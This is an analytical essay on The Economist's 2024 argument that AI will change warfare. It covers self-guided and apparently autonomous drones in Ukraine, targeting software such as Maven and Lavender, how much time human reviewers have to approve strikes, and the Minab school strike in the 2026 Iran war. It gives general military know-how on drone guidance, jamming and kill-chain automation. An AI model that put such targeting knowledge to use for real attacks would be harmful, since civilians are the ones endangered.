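# The Economist's 2024 argument that AI will transform the character of warfare

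## What The Economist argued in June 2024

*AI will transform the character of warfare* (2024) is a leader, an unsigned editorial giving a newspaper's own opinion, from The Economist's issue of 22 June 2024. The newspaper argued that artificial intelligence would soon become central to how armies fight, mainly through software that finds targets and advises commanders, and that the speed of such software could make wars harder for people to supervise and to stop. The leader drew on reporting in a long briefing published alongside it, *Model major-general* (2024), also headlined "How AI is changing warfare". Nearly all the officers, engineers, lawyers and trials cited are in the briefing. In the much shorter leader, the newspaper drew its conclusions, made several forecasts that are not in the briefing, and recommended what governments should do.

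The newspaper gave three reasons for expecting rapid change. Russia and Ukraine, then in the third year of full-scale war, were fitting cheap chips to their drones. AI had become far better at recognising objects and solving problems. America and China each saw the technology as the key to military superiority. The briefing also discussed Gaza, where an Israeli magazine had reported that the army used a tool named Lavender to identify thousands of Palestinians as targets, with only cursory human checks. The army replied that Lavender was simply a database. The briefing illustrated the rivalry between America and China with a count by the data firm Epoch AI: America produced 61 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and China 15, though none of them was yet running in a military system.

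### The chain of claims

Two military terms run through the argument. The kill chain is the series of steps from searching for a target to attacking it. Command and control means the people, procedures and systems by which commanders direct their forces. With those in hand, the case in the leader goes roughly like this:

1. Cheap chips let drones survive jamming, the radio interference that cuts a drone's link to its pilot or its satellite navigation. Onboard software steers the drone over the last stretch to the target, which engineers call terminal guidance. The Economist reported this as already routine in Ukraine. It forecast that armies should "soon" field far more low-cost munitions as a result, and "eventually" swarms that direct themselves.
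2. Software finds targets faster. The newspaper wrote in the present tense that AI "can" pick every tank out of a thousand satellite images, tell decoys from real equipment and match a weapon to a threat. Systems that grasp a whole battlefield "may" follow "in due course", and AI joined to robots is "likely" to destroy targets at unprecedented speed.
3. People move from in the loop to on the loop. In the loop, a person approves each attack; on the loop, a person supervises and can intervene. The Economist described approval of each lethal decision as the practice of 2024, and supervision as something that "may" replace it once minutes or seconds separate finding a target from striking it.
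4. Judgments become opaque. Officers will find the software's advice harder to check, and checking will cost time that an enemy can use. This is forecast throughout.
5. Truces get harder and striking first gets more tempting. The newspaper predicted with a flat "will" that faster combat and fewer pauses would hamper negotiation. It was less sure who gains: speed "may" favour defenders, who can hunker down while attackers expose themselves, or it "may" tempt attackers to hit the other side's sensors and networks before anything else.
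6. Mass and big countries gain. An army whose software picks out tens of thousands of targets needs tens of thousands of weapons, and the secure cloud servers and data behind the software are very expensive. The growing weight of mass is "likely", in the newspaper's word.
7. Governments must agree restraints beforehand, because war of this kind is "likely" to push international law to the margins. The Economist wanted AI kept away from control of nuclear weapons, hotlines between human leaders, and software with a value on human life written into it.

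The reported facts are mostly at the top of this list, and there are none from the fourth item on. The briefing supports the early claims with interviews and examples, but it doesn't cover truces, pre-emptive attack or how many weapons an AI-equipped army would need. The leader's forecasts on those subjects rest on reasoning alone. The leader also states the opening claim more firmly than the briefing does. It says the chips "routinely" guide drones, while the briefing says the technology "remains immature" and struggles with smoke, clutter and decoys.

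The middle step of the argument is that armies loosen their control of the software because they expect to lose to an enemy who loosens it more. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether human checking makes armies lose battles. One British officer told The Economist that, in the conventional wars of the day, a person could nearly always find time to approve or refuse a strike. The newspaper thought this less certain in a high-intensity war against Russia or China, the kind of war the leader is mostly about.

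### The software behind the drones

The Economist's leader gave drones as its first example of AI at work in a present-day war, but argued that "what is most visible about military AI is not what is most important". It placed drones at the last step of the kill chain and the deeper change in the steps before it. Clint Hinote and Mick Ryan, retired American and Australian generals quoted in the briefing, likewise argued that drones alone disrupt war but transform it only when combined with digital command systems and a mesh of military and civilian sensors.

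Most of this software is what specialists call a decision-support system, which combines data and suggests targets, weapons or plans to a human. The idea is old, and the briefing's examples include American computers that processed sound and smell data from sensors in Vietnam. Another example, suggested by the researcher Rupert Barrett-Taylor, is the programs that turned phone records into charts of suspected insurgent networks after 2001. Faster computers, better algorithms and many more sensors have since blurred the line between making sense of data and acting on it. A Ukrainian program, GIS Arta, collates data on Russian positions and can already rank potential targets by a commander's preferences. Barrett-Taylor has become a critic of this trend. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argued that armies increasingly fight a "one-dimensional, digital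 representation of the enemy".

Considering military AI beyond drones also changes the question of human control. Diplomats at the United Nations have argued for years about autonomous weapon systems, roughly weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, but they cannot agree on which weapons count. The International Committee of the Red Cross includes any weapon that chooses its target from a general profile, such as any tank rather than one particular tank, and many drones in Ukraine would qualify. Britain uses a much stricter definition, reserving "fully" autonomous for weapons that identify, select and attack without "context-appropriate human involvement". The Economist pointed out that neither definition is a good guide to which systems cause problems. A highly autonomous drone might cause little trouble in an area with known military targets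 and no civilians, while a program that only suggests targets can be worse if officers approve its suggestions without thinking.

The briefing's main example is a British trial. According to The Economist, the Royal Navy asked Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, in late 2021 for a better way to coordinate a hypothetical commando team in the Caribbean with a frigate's missiles. BAE Systems, Anduril and other arms firms joined in, and within 12 weeks the group demonstrated a system called StormCloud in Somerset. Advanced radios linked marines, drones and other sensors in a mesh, so each could use what the others detected. Small rugged computers, strapped to vehicles with bungee cables, processed some of the data on the spot, and satellites relayed data to distant servers. Command-and-control software then monitored an area, assigned the drones their routes, identified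 objects on the ground and suggested which weapon should strike which target.

An officer involved called the result the "world's most advanced kill chain" and "miles ahead" of a conventional headquarters in speed and reliability, but the briefing gives no timings or error rates. The Royal Navy (2022) described the event somewhat differently. It reported in June 2022 that Amazon and more than 20 smaller firms had shown drones, apps and cloud software for humanitarian disaster missions at a commando base in Taunton, while Microsoft worked separately on a command system for warfighting. The accounts may cover different parts of one programme, but a June date does not fit well with 12 weeks from late 2021, and the navy's version reads more like two parallel demonstrations than a single kill chain.

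Progress afterwards was slow. StormCloud's second version received £10m, which The Economist called "pocket money in the world of defence". Internal politics and the red tape around accrediting new technology held it back. An officer on the project reckoned that if Britain were seriously worried about war, it would have spent more than £100m and deployed the system within weeks or months.

The briefing also quoted Sir Chris Deverell, a retired British general, who complained that people talk as if AI were everywhere in defence "when it is almost nowhere", and that the Ministry of Defence engaged in "innovation theatre". The Pentagon spent less than 1% of its budget on software, a figure that defence start-ups often repeat. Jacob Stokes of CNAS, an American think-tank, saw no meaningful AI-enabled autonomy in China's arsenal. The leader described machine intelligence as "about to become pivotal",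 while the briefing in the same issue called the transformation "stubbornly distant in many respects". Both can be true if prototypes work and institutions are slow to buy them, but the leader gives no dates for its forecasts, so it is hard to say how much the two pieces disagree.

Later uses of the briefing repeated this caution. In July 2024 CNAS reposted the passage that quotes Stokes, under the title *How AI is changing warfare* (2024). In August Heras (2024) summarised the briefing in Spanish for Mexico's national university, in *Model major-general. How AI is changing warfare*, and concluded that an AI revolution remained a distant possibility for most national armies. Heras also wrongly credited Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, with spotting 93,000 war-related fires in Ukraine that The Economist's own tracker had found. Both uses are minor, and neither is evidence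 that the briefing influenced policy.

### Nature and character

"Character" has a technical meaning in the leader's title. Many military writers, drawing on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, distinguish war's character, which is how people fight in a given period, from its nature, which they think never changes. They describe that nature as organised violence for political ends, amid fear, chance and poor information.

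Milley and Schmidt (2024), in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, gave an example. In the American Revolution, infantry could fire a volley of muskets and then charge with bayonets, because they could cross the gap before the enemy reloaded. By the Civil War, soldiers had rifled barrels that were more accurate and, on this account, much quicker to reload. Defenders cut down charging infantry, which made a once sensible tactic suicidal, and generals turned to snipers and trenches. The political purpose and the fear had not changed.

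Mark Milley, America's most senior military officer until 2023, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who has long invested in defence technology, published an essay in Foreign Affairs a few months after the leader. They shared its view that AI is changing war's character but disagreed with it about who benefits. They argued that cheap drones make attacking easier and help armed groups with little money, whereas The Economist expected big countries to gain and thought defenders might too. Even they struggled to use the terms consistently, calling the nature of war "arguably, immutable" shortly after writing that new technology "is transforming the nature of warfare".

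In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) found that Russian military thinkers, like Western ones, separate war's unchanging nature from its historical character. They also found that China's leadership officially defines the current "form of warfare", a concept close to the Russian idea of character.

A change in the character of war does not necessarily change its results, either. An undated essay from the Hoover Institution cites the military historian Trevor Dupuy, who estimated that Napoleon's army advanced on Moscow at about 14 kilometres a day in 1812, and Hitler's, with tanks, at about 10 in 1941. The comparison is rough because the Russians spent much of 1812 retreating, but it is evidence against assuming that faster machines make wars faster.

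The distinction matters because, if AI changes only war's character, what people have learned about fear, bluff and escalation remains a guide. According to Military Strategy Magazine, the strategist Colin Gray took that side about an earlier, "information-based" revolution in military affairs, accepting that it might change how armies fight but denying that it would change what war is. Frank Hoffman of America's National Defence University has been less sure. In CNAS's excerpt of *Getting to grips with military robotics*, Hoffman suggested that will, fear and "the human spark of genius" may count for less.

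The briefing presents Kenneth Payne of King's College London as the leading believer in a change in the nature of war. It quotes Payne's prediction that fused human and machine intelligence would be "perhaps the most revolutionary change since the discovery of writing". Payne's actual claim is narrower than that suggests. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that human minds still made the decisions after the arrival of gunpowder, steam and even nuclear weapons, but that AI may change this. On a Carnegie Council (2021) podcast, Payne said that violence, emotion and chance would all remain, and that the change lay in who decides. Machines would first take over tactical choices, such as how an aircraft fights, and then perhaps the work of combining many such fights into a campaign. Strategy would stay with people for Payne's lifetime, because it depends on judging things like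 what an enemy intends and how hard that enemy will fight. Payne said there has to be a "firebreak" somewhere between tactics and strategy where humans come back in, but admitted that nobody knows where.

The leader's title places it with those who expect only the character of war to change, but its fourth claim comes close to Payne's view. If officers receive "oracular" judgments that they cannot examine and dare not refuse, the machine has in practice made the decision. Payne used the same image more hopefully in 2018, arguing that an AI "oracle" could test received wisdom and would be free of groupthink and over-optimism, while conceding that the inner logic of a neural network was something of a black box.

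Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy also at King's, proposed in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (2023) that AI's military effect be judged by "the character of warfare as a violent duel" as much as by the quality of the AI. In evidence a month earlier to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), Freedman had argued that each side in such a duel resists and adapts, so technology does not dictate the form a war takes. Freedman called the belief in a decisive first blow a recurring fantasy with disastrous consequences. Freedman also said that new methods are added to old ones, as in Ukraine, where some soldiers were fighting almost hand to hand in trenches while others used satellite links to direct artillery. Freedman repeated this last point in a foreword to Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie's *Human, Machine, War* (2025), adding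 that machines "can tell you how to fight wars but not why".

Freedman also told the committee that, as a rule of thumb, AI does well on narrow problems with plenty of information and gets more confusing the more broadly the problem is set. Israel's Iron Dome, which works out within seconds where incoming missiles will land and which to intercept, is a good example of a narrow problem. Homing in on a tank that a pilot has already chosen is also fairly narrow. The rule complicates the leader's argument because the use The Economist thought mattered most, advising a general on a whole battlefield, is a broad problem in which an enemy is working to corrupt the data.

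## Self-guided drones and the demand for large numbers of weapons

The Economist argues that cheap chips let drones keep working despite jamming, and that armies therefore need far more low-cost weapons. The war in Ukraine has produced fairly good evidence that the chips help. There is much weaker evidence that they increase the number of weapons an army needs, or that big countries gain most.

### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

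Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The video and controls depend on a radio link, which jammers drown out with strong noise on the same frequencies. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think-tank CSIS in March 2025, describes Russia's use of portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres and larger ones to disrupt much wider areas. The portable jammers cut the link during the final approach, when the pilot most needs it. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones.

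With terminal guidance, the pilot flies towards the target, finds it on the screen and marks it. Software on the drone then tracks the object and steers towards it, even if the link to the pilot drops. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight outside Kyiv. A pilot working for The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, selected an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew to the car by itself. In this model, the software takes over for the last 500 metres.

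Self-guided drones need a clear picture of their target. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, explained that detection becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels across, which makes the camera as important as the software. Smoke, fog, snow and darkness make detection harder still. The simplest programs follow whatever stands out by contrast and movement, without identifying it, so they can switch to a nearby object by mistake. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

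Programs that recognise types of target have a different weakness, because they rely on the target looking like the images in their training data. Euromaidan Press reported that after Ukraine's Spiderweb attack on Russian aircraft, the Russians put tyres and fresh paint on their planes to confuse such software. Both armies also use decoys, such as inflatable tanks. CSIS credited recognition software with countering decoys, but also listed decoys among the software's main unsolved problems. A Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests the software still missed many targets that people could see.

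A cable is a simpler answer to jamming. The drone unwinds a thin optical fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries the video and commands, so jammers cannot block them. Wire-guided weapons are decades old. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both armies ran into trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and put their effort into fibre-optic drones instead. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri, even said that the cable had made the drone-jamming race obsolete. But Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, pointed out that the cable's weight reduces the explosive a drone can carry and the time it can stay in the air.

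The cable matters to The Economist's argument because it keeps a person in control until impact, despite jamming. Jamming therefore forces an army to let software guide the final approach only when the target is too far away, or the payload too heavy, for a cable.

### What terminal guidance is worth

CSIS reported that self-guidance raises the share of strikes that succeed from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that one or two drones can often do what had taken eight or nine. The two claims are consistent. If each drone independently has the same chance *p* of hitting, a hit takes 1/*p* drones on average, which is five to ten drones at 10–20% and about 1.3 at 70–80%.

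These figures come from interviews. CSIS wrote that people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies make the equipment, and CSIS cited no strike records or controlled trial. CSIS also defined success loosely. Operators expect a self-guided drone to land within a "reasonable" radius, so it will probably hit the tank but perhaps not where the armour is thin. Destroying a tank must therefore take more drones, on average, than hitting one.

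The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS summarised it as making a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is right if the success rate without self-guidance is 20%. From 10%, the improvement is seven- or eightfold. But CSIS found that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time. They need only two or three drones per hit without the software, so it might improve their odds by less than half. Its main value may be that it lets novices do expert work. Soldiers learn to use it in between half an hour and a day, which matters a great deal to an army that is short of people.

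Real attacks also aren't independent of one another. Fog or a good decoy that defeats one drone will probably defeat the next, and an army then needs more than 1/*p* drones.

Higher success rates complicate the argument that armies will need large numbers of weapons. To hit 10,000 targets, an army needs about 67,000 drones at a 15% success rate but about 13,000 at 75%, so better guidance on its own cuts the demand for weapons by four-fifths. Demand grows only if the army now attacks more than five times as many targets, either because its software finds more of them or because cheaper hits make lesser targets, such as a single truck, worth attacking. The Economist expected the software to find more targets. That may turn out to be right, but the case for mass then depends on target-finding and not directly on terminal guidance.

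### From 10,000 drones to common use

In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features. CSIS compared this with a total of nearly 2m drones, which it described in one place as built that year and in another as contracted. About one drone in 200 therefore had AI features. Some units may also have fitted guidance modules to ordinary drones, but The Economist's statement in June 2024 that chips "routinely" guided drones in Ukraine looks premature.

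A year later, in June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither army was yet using such drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, called the technology "raw". It usually worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but it had trouble with moving targets, and the cameras on first-person-view drones couldn't recognise a target 500 metres away. Only three months earlier, CSIS had given an average recognition range of 1km in combat. The manufacturer's account deserves more weight than the usual industry claim because it was unflattering to its own business.

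Self-guided drones then spread quickly, perhaps faster in Russia. Bondar of CSIS reported that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone with a foam and plywood airframe, now comes with basic terminal guidance. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version, against about 400 of the far more expensive Lancets. If those numbers are roughly right, the Institute for the Study of War's finding was out of date within months.

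The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) described Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance attacking Russian supply lines more than 100km behind the front. Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, told the outlet in August 2026 that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use at the front and that more than 200 companies were developing AI drones. These counts of products and firms don't show what share of drones have the software. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою*, a Ukrainian news report from the same month, gave the ministry's goal as machine vision and AI on every drone at the front, which implies that many still lacked them. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, reports Ukraine's claim that its AI-assisted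 strikes rose tenfold in 2026, but the increase is hard to interpret without a starting figure.

The Fourth Law's cheapest module cost $150 in August 2026. CSIS had put the same firm's module at $50 to $100 a year and a half earlier, so there is no sign of prices falling, though one figure may be a production cost and the other a retail price. The difference hardly matters for an average pilot, because a module that raises the success rate fivefold pays for itself if it costs less than four times as much as the drone. For an expert whose success rate rises from 50% to 70%, the module must cost less than 40% of the drone's price, so a $150 module pays for itself only on drones that cost more than $375.

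Nobody has published a reliable measure of how well the current systems work. The Strategist noted that many manufacturers rushed out AI targeting early in the war and that not all of it was effective. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, wants the industry to adopt standard benchmarks like those for language models.

### Whether fully autonomous weapons exist

Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The system is the V2U, a drone with a warhead of up to 3kg and a range of roughly 40 to 60km. Ukrainian specialists who took apart V2Us from June and July 2025 found modems, which could have connected the drones to an operator. V2Us from October and November had an onboard computer powerful enough to search for targets but no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could approve or call off an attack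 once the drone was in the air.

Bondar also described an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and then attacked together. This is the most striking evidence that the drones choose their own targets, but they still had modems then, so an operator could have been involved. The later drones, which had no modems, certainly flew without an operator, but they may have been flying to a place someone had chosen in advance rather than selecting targets. The computer, the recovered software and the drones' behaviour together make Bondar's "likely" reasonable, but Bondar's introduction goes too far in treating the arrival of fully autonomous weapons as something the war has already revealed.

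Euromaidan Press concluded the opposite after interviewing more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts. It reported that weapons that navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot "don't exist yet". But one interviewee, a developer who makes drones for the National Guard and uses the call sign Walrus, said that both sides already had the capability and rarely used it. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that automatic decision-making was still missing. Yet in June 2025 the institute had relayed a Ukrainian expert's account of a Russian drone that needed no operator to authorise its final strike. That drone, probably the V2U judging by the description, was reportedly flying 30 to 50 times a day in tests.

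Much of the dispute is about definitions. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets by itself. An ordinary lock-on drone doesn't qualify, because a pilot selects the target. A V2U that searches an area for vehicles with no link to an operator does qualify, even if it often chooses badly. The Red Cross's test, based on a general target profile, gives the same results for both drones. The Economist's remark that many drones in Ukraine would meet that test is therefore true only of drones that select their own targets, not of the common kind that follows a vehicle marked by a pilot.

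Britain's stricter definition might exclude even the V2U, because a government could argue that there was enough human involvement when someone in the Russian army decided where and when to send it and what sort of object it should look for. Some of Euromaidan Press's interviewees applied an even tougher standard, since they doubted that anyone could make such weapons reliable at scale. But an unreliable weapon can still be autonomous, and that combination is the most dangerous for civilians nearby.

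Official statements about autonomous drones are hard to compare because Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon and its soldiers often use "autonomous" to mean "unmanned". McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, avoided this problem by asking about scale. McAuliffe wrote that fully autonomous drones had not come to dominate the battlefield by September 2026, but that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years. This is consistent with Bondar's evidence and with most of what the interviewees said.

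### Swarms

The Economist expected that swarms would "eventually" direct themselves, and that timing still seems about right. CSIS described a true swarm as one whose drones communicate, make decisions and adapt together. In March 2025 it found only small experiments. An attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 used dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely.

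The V2U is the nearest thing to a swarm in combat. Six or seven fly in formation, and if air defences destroy one, the others take evasive action and regroup. Bondar thought that they might recognise one another by markings on their wings, but said this was an inference that nobody could confirm. Since 2021 Kronshtadt, a Russian manufacturer, had been promoting a far more ambitious system, in which a large unmanned aircraft would direct up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Ukrainian soldiers told CSIS that they had not seen such a system. Because Russia readily sends half-finished weapons into battle, Bondar inferred that the system had never got beyond a concept. Kostiuk and colleagues found that communications and software were still too unreliable for swarms and that small teams of people and machines worked better.

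Until that changes, flying many drones will require many pilots. Walrus expected autonomy to let one operator attack several targets at once, which would help Ukraine more than Russia. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists, including civilians, by 2030.

### Whether mass favours big countries

Ukraine's experience is the obvious objection to The Economist's view that big countries will gain. Ukraine has far fewer people than Russia and a much smaller economy, yet its industry was making or taking orders for millions of drones in 2024. Its uncrewed boats helped push back a much stronger Russian fleet and secure export routes, which Kostiuk and colleagues considered a lesson for small and mid-sized countries. Wealth clearly doesn't guarantee large numbers of weapons, since American industry was slow to produce in quantity. When Ukraine ordered more than 200 V-BAT drones from the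 American firm Shield AI, the company could make only 120 a year, although the V-BAT is a long-range reconnaissance aircraft and not comparable with a cheap attack drone.

The software on these drones also doesn't need the expensive servers that The Economist expected to favour the rich. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms were training small models on small sets of images, often starting from free, open-source programs. The firms do need recent footage of enemy equipment, because the models go out of date as the enemy changes its camouflage. Ukraine collects that footage every day, but countries at peace can't easily get it.

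Ukraine has had outside help, though. The Institute for the Study of War reported shortages of investment, computing power and AI specialists, and President Volodymyr Zelensky asked partners in January 2025 for more money to expand drone production. Ukraine's experience is stronger evidence that a mid-sized country can produce weapons in large numbers with help from rich partners than that it could do so alone.

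Russia's record is relevant to the related idea that centralised armies will struggle with this technology. The Institute for the Study of War suggested in June 2025 that the Kremlin's increasing control over volunteer groups might stifle the innovation behind much of Russia's progress. It cited a defence-ministry drone centre at the base of the Sudoplatov volunteer battalion, which had reportedly made cheap drones that were easy to jam. Kronshtadt's failure also fits the idea, since the company relied on state contracts and by August 2025 appeared to be heading for bankruptcy.

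Volunteers designed the Molniya drone in garages at a reported cost of $300 each. Once it had proved itself in battle, the state paid for its mass production by a company named Sudoplatov. The defence ministry similarly absorbed experienced volunteer units into Rubicon, a drone unit and training centre it set up in August 2024. According to The Strategist, Russia was also the first to use fibre-optic drones at scale. Central control seems to have hindered the invention of drones but helped Russia produce them in large numbers, which may matter more if mass is what counts.

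America and China, the two countries The Economist had most in mind, have so far affected this contest mainly as suppliers, and neither has been able to use that position to control who gets the weapons. Bondar examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in America, despite sanctions, and less than 9% from China. China has banned the sale of important drone parts to Ukraine, but Ukraine has kept building drones in huge numbers.

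The war in Ukraine is weaker evidence of how well their own armies would use them. Jacob Stokes judged in 2024 that China's arsenal had no meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. China's army isn't fighting in Ukraine and has had no comparable pressure to adapt. It may still be learning from the war. Kostiuk and colleagues warned that NATO could lose its technological edge as battlefield data go into training Chinese as well as Russian models.

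## Software that finds targets and the people who approve them

Better guidance lets each drone hit more often, so an army's demand for weapons depends largely on how quickly it finds targets. The Economist expected software to speed up that search and to leave people less time to approve each attack. America's war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has tested both expectations.

### One target through the kill chain

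An army looking for a missile launcher at the edge of a wood can watch the area with drones, satellites, radars and radio receivers, but these collect far more data than analysts can look through. The Pentagon set up Maven in 2017 to deal with this problem, after drones over Afghanistan and Iraq had produced huge amounts of video. According to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill chain*, an essay on the system's history, Google abandoned the contract in 2018 and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took it over.

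A neural network trained on thousands of labelled pictures then marks part of an image as a probable launcher. Ukraine does this with Vezha, which scans live drone video inside Delta, the armed forces' battlefield-management system. Danylo Tsvok of the defence ministry's AI centre told The Strategist that the software detects roughly 70% of enemy hardware, in about 2.2 seconds. Tsvok gave no rate of false alarms, which is needed to judge the detection rate because a program can find more targets simply by marking more objects.

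Software can then compare the sighting with other evidence, such as a radar signal from the same place, and put everything on one map. It can also rank the launcher against other targets, as Ukraine's GIS Arta does, and suggest who should attack it and with what. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that in Iran Maven combined the data, identified the best-placed unit and proposed directions of attack and munitions.

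An officer then decides whether the launcher is a lawful target, whether it is worth a missile, and whether an attack would harm too many civilians. If the officer approves, a crew fires, and somebody should check afterwards what the missile hit.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that Maven lets staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Much of that saving probably comes from bringing the work into one program, which requires no great advance in AI. The Economist's *Wars are hard to win* (2026), a farewell essay by the newspaper's defence editor, describes British targeting staff using more than 270 applications on 20 computer systems, some of them so incompatible that a person in a swivel chair has to roll from one terminal to another.

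Human approval looks slower when software speeds up the rest of the work of preparing a strike. If a strike takes three hours to prepare, including ten minutes for an officer to approve it, approval takes about 6% of the time. If software cuts the rest of the work to five minutes, the same ten minutes become two-thirds of the total. Yossi Sariel, who led an elite Israeli intelligence unit, complained in a 2021 book of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The Economist's 2024 briefing quoted his prediction that people and machines together could produce thousands of new targets a day.

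Israel's Lavender system deals with people, who can be harder to identify than missile launchers. A launcher has a distinctive shape, but a militant may look like anyone else, so software has to infer who is a militant from phone records and other intelligence. The army called Lavender just a database for cross-referencing intelligence, while The Economist thought it was probably a decision-support system. The two descriptions overlap, since cross-referencing intelligence can be a large part of producing a list of suspects. The more important dispute is about how carefully officers checked the names. +972 Magazine reported that they gave them only a cursory look. If so, The Economist blamed permissive rules and lax operators more than the software.

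### How long a person has to decide

The defence editor's essay gives three rates at which an army might produce targets. For each rate, the table shows how many seconds a single reviewer working around the clock would have per target, and how many reviewers would need to be on duty at all times to spend ten minutes on each target.

| Targets a day | Seconds per target for one reviewer | Reviewers on duty at ten minutes per target |
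|---|---|---|
| 400 | 216 | 3 |
| 1,500 | 58 | 11 |
| 5,000 | 17 | 35 |

Only the first rate comes from a real war. It is the essay's figure for the American campaign in Iran, and it is consistent with the 13,000 targets struck in roughly the first month. The second is a goal that Brigadier General Steve Carpenter set for an American command in Europe. He spoke of "developing" targets, which is an earlier stage than attacking them, and one of his colleagues admitted that the goal was "beyond…human scope". The third comes from a book on Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reported that people think the system could produce 5,000 targets a day when combined with large language models.

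Keeping 35 reviewers on duty around the clock takes about 105 people working eight-hour shifts, plus cover for leave and illness. That is a small number for an army that can afford Maven. Even if each review took an hour, the army would need about 210 reviewers on duty, which would be expensive but possible. A large number of targets therefore doesn't by itself force an army to stop having people review them.

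Extra staff can't help, though, if a launcher will drive away in five minutes and a review takes ten. In such cases, a commander might approve a type of target in a given area beforehand and let people supervise the attacks, which is what The Economist meant by being "on the loop". Its argument works for moving launchers and incoming missiles but is much weaker for barracks, bridges and other fixed targets.

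The Iran war has not yet provided a clear case of the change The Economist predicted. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reported that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day but that "humans still pulled the trigger". The more visible danger was that approval would become a formality. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also quoted his warning that a design flaw can cause outsized problems when software does so much of the work.

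Armies buy this software partly to avoid having to hire more reviewers. The American army began testing Maven in 2020 in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, the exercises were meant to find out whether a small team could have the targeting capacity of a full theatre operation.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Researchers at Airwars, which documents civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes months of open-source research to confirm their names. Other counts vary, and some early ones were as high as 175.

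A preliminary American military inquiry found that the United States was responsible for the strike and that the missile was a Tomahawk, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. President Donald Trump had blamed Iran. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, and satellite images showed a sports field, new public entrances and walls painted blue and pink. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target in the data it gave Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

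More of the investigators' findings emerged in September. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a Chinese state-television summary of American reporting, says that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

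CNN's sources had given a different account in July. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry warnings to recheck old intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if one program carried the warnings and staff were looking at another. The Pentagon needs to connect its databases if nobody saw a warning, but better software may not help if officials saw the warnings and went ahead anyway.

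In October Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but any program that matches weapons to a list of military sites will recommend a school if the list calls it a military site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also reported that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Early reports suggested that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, played a role, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

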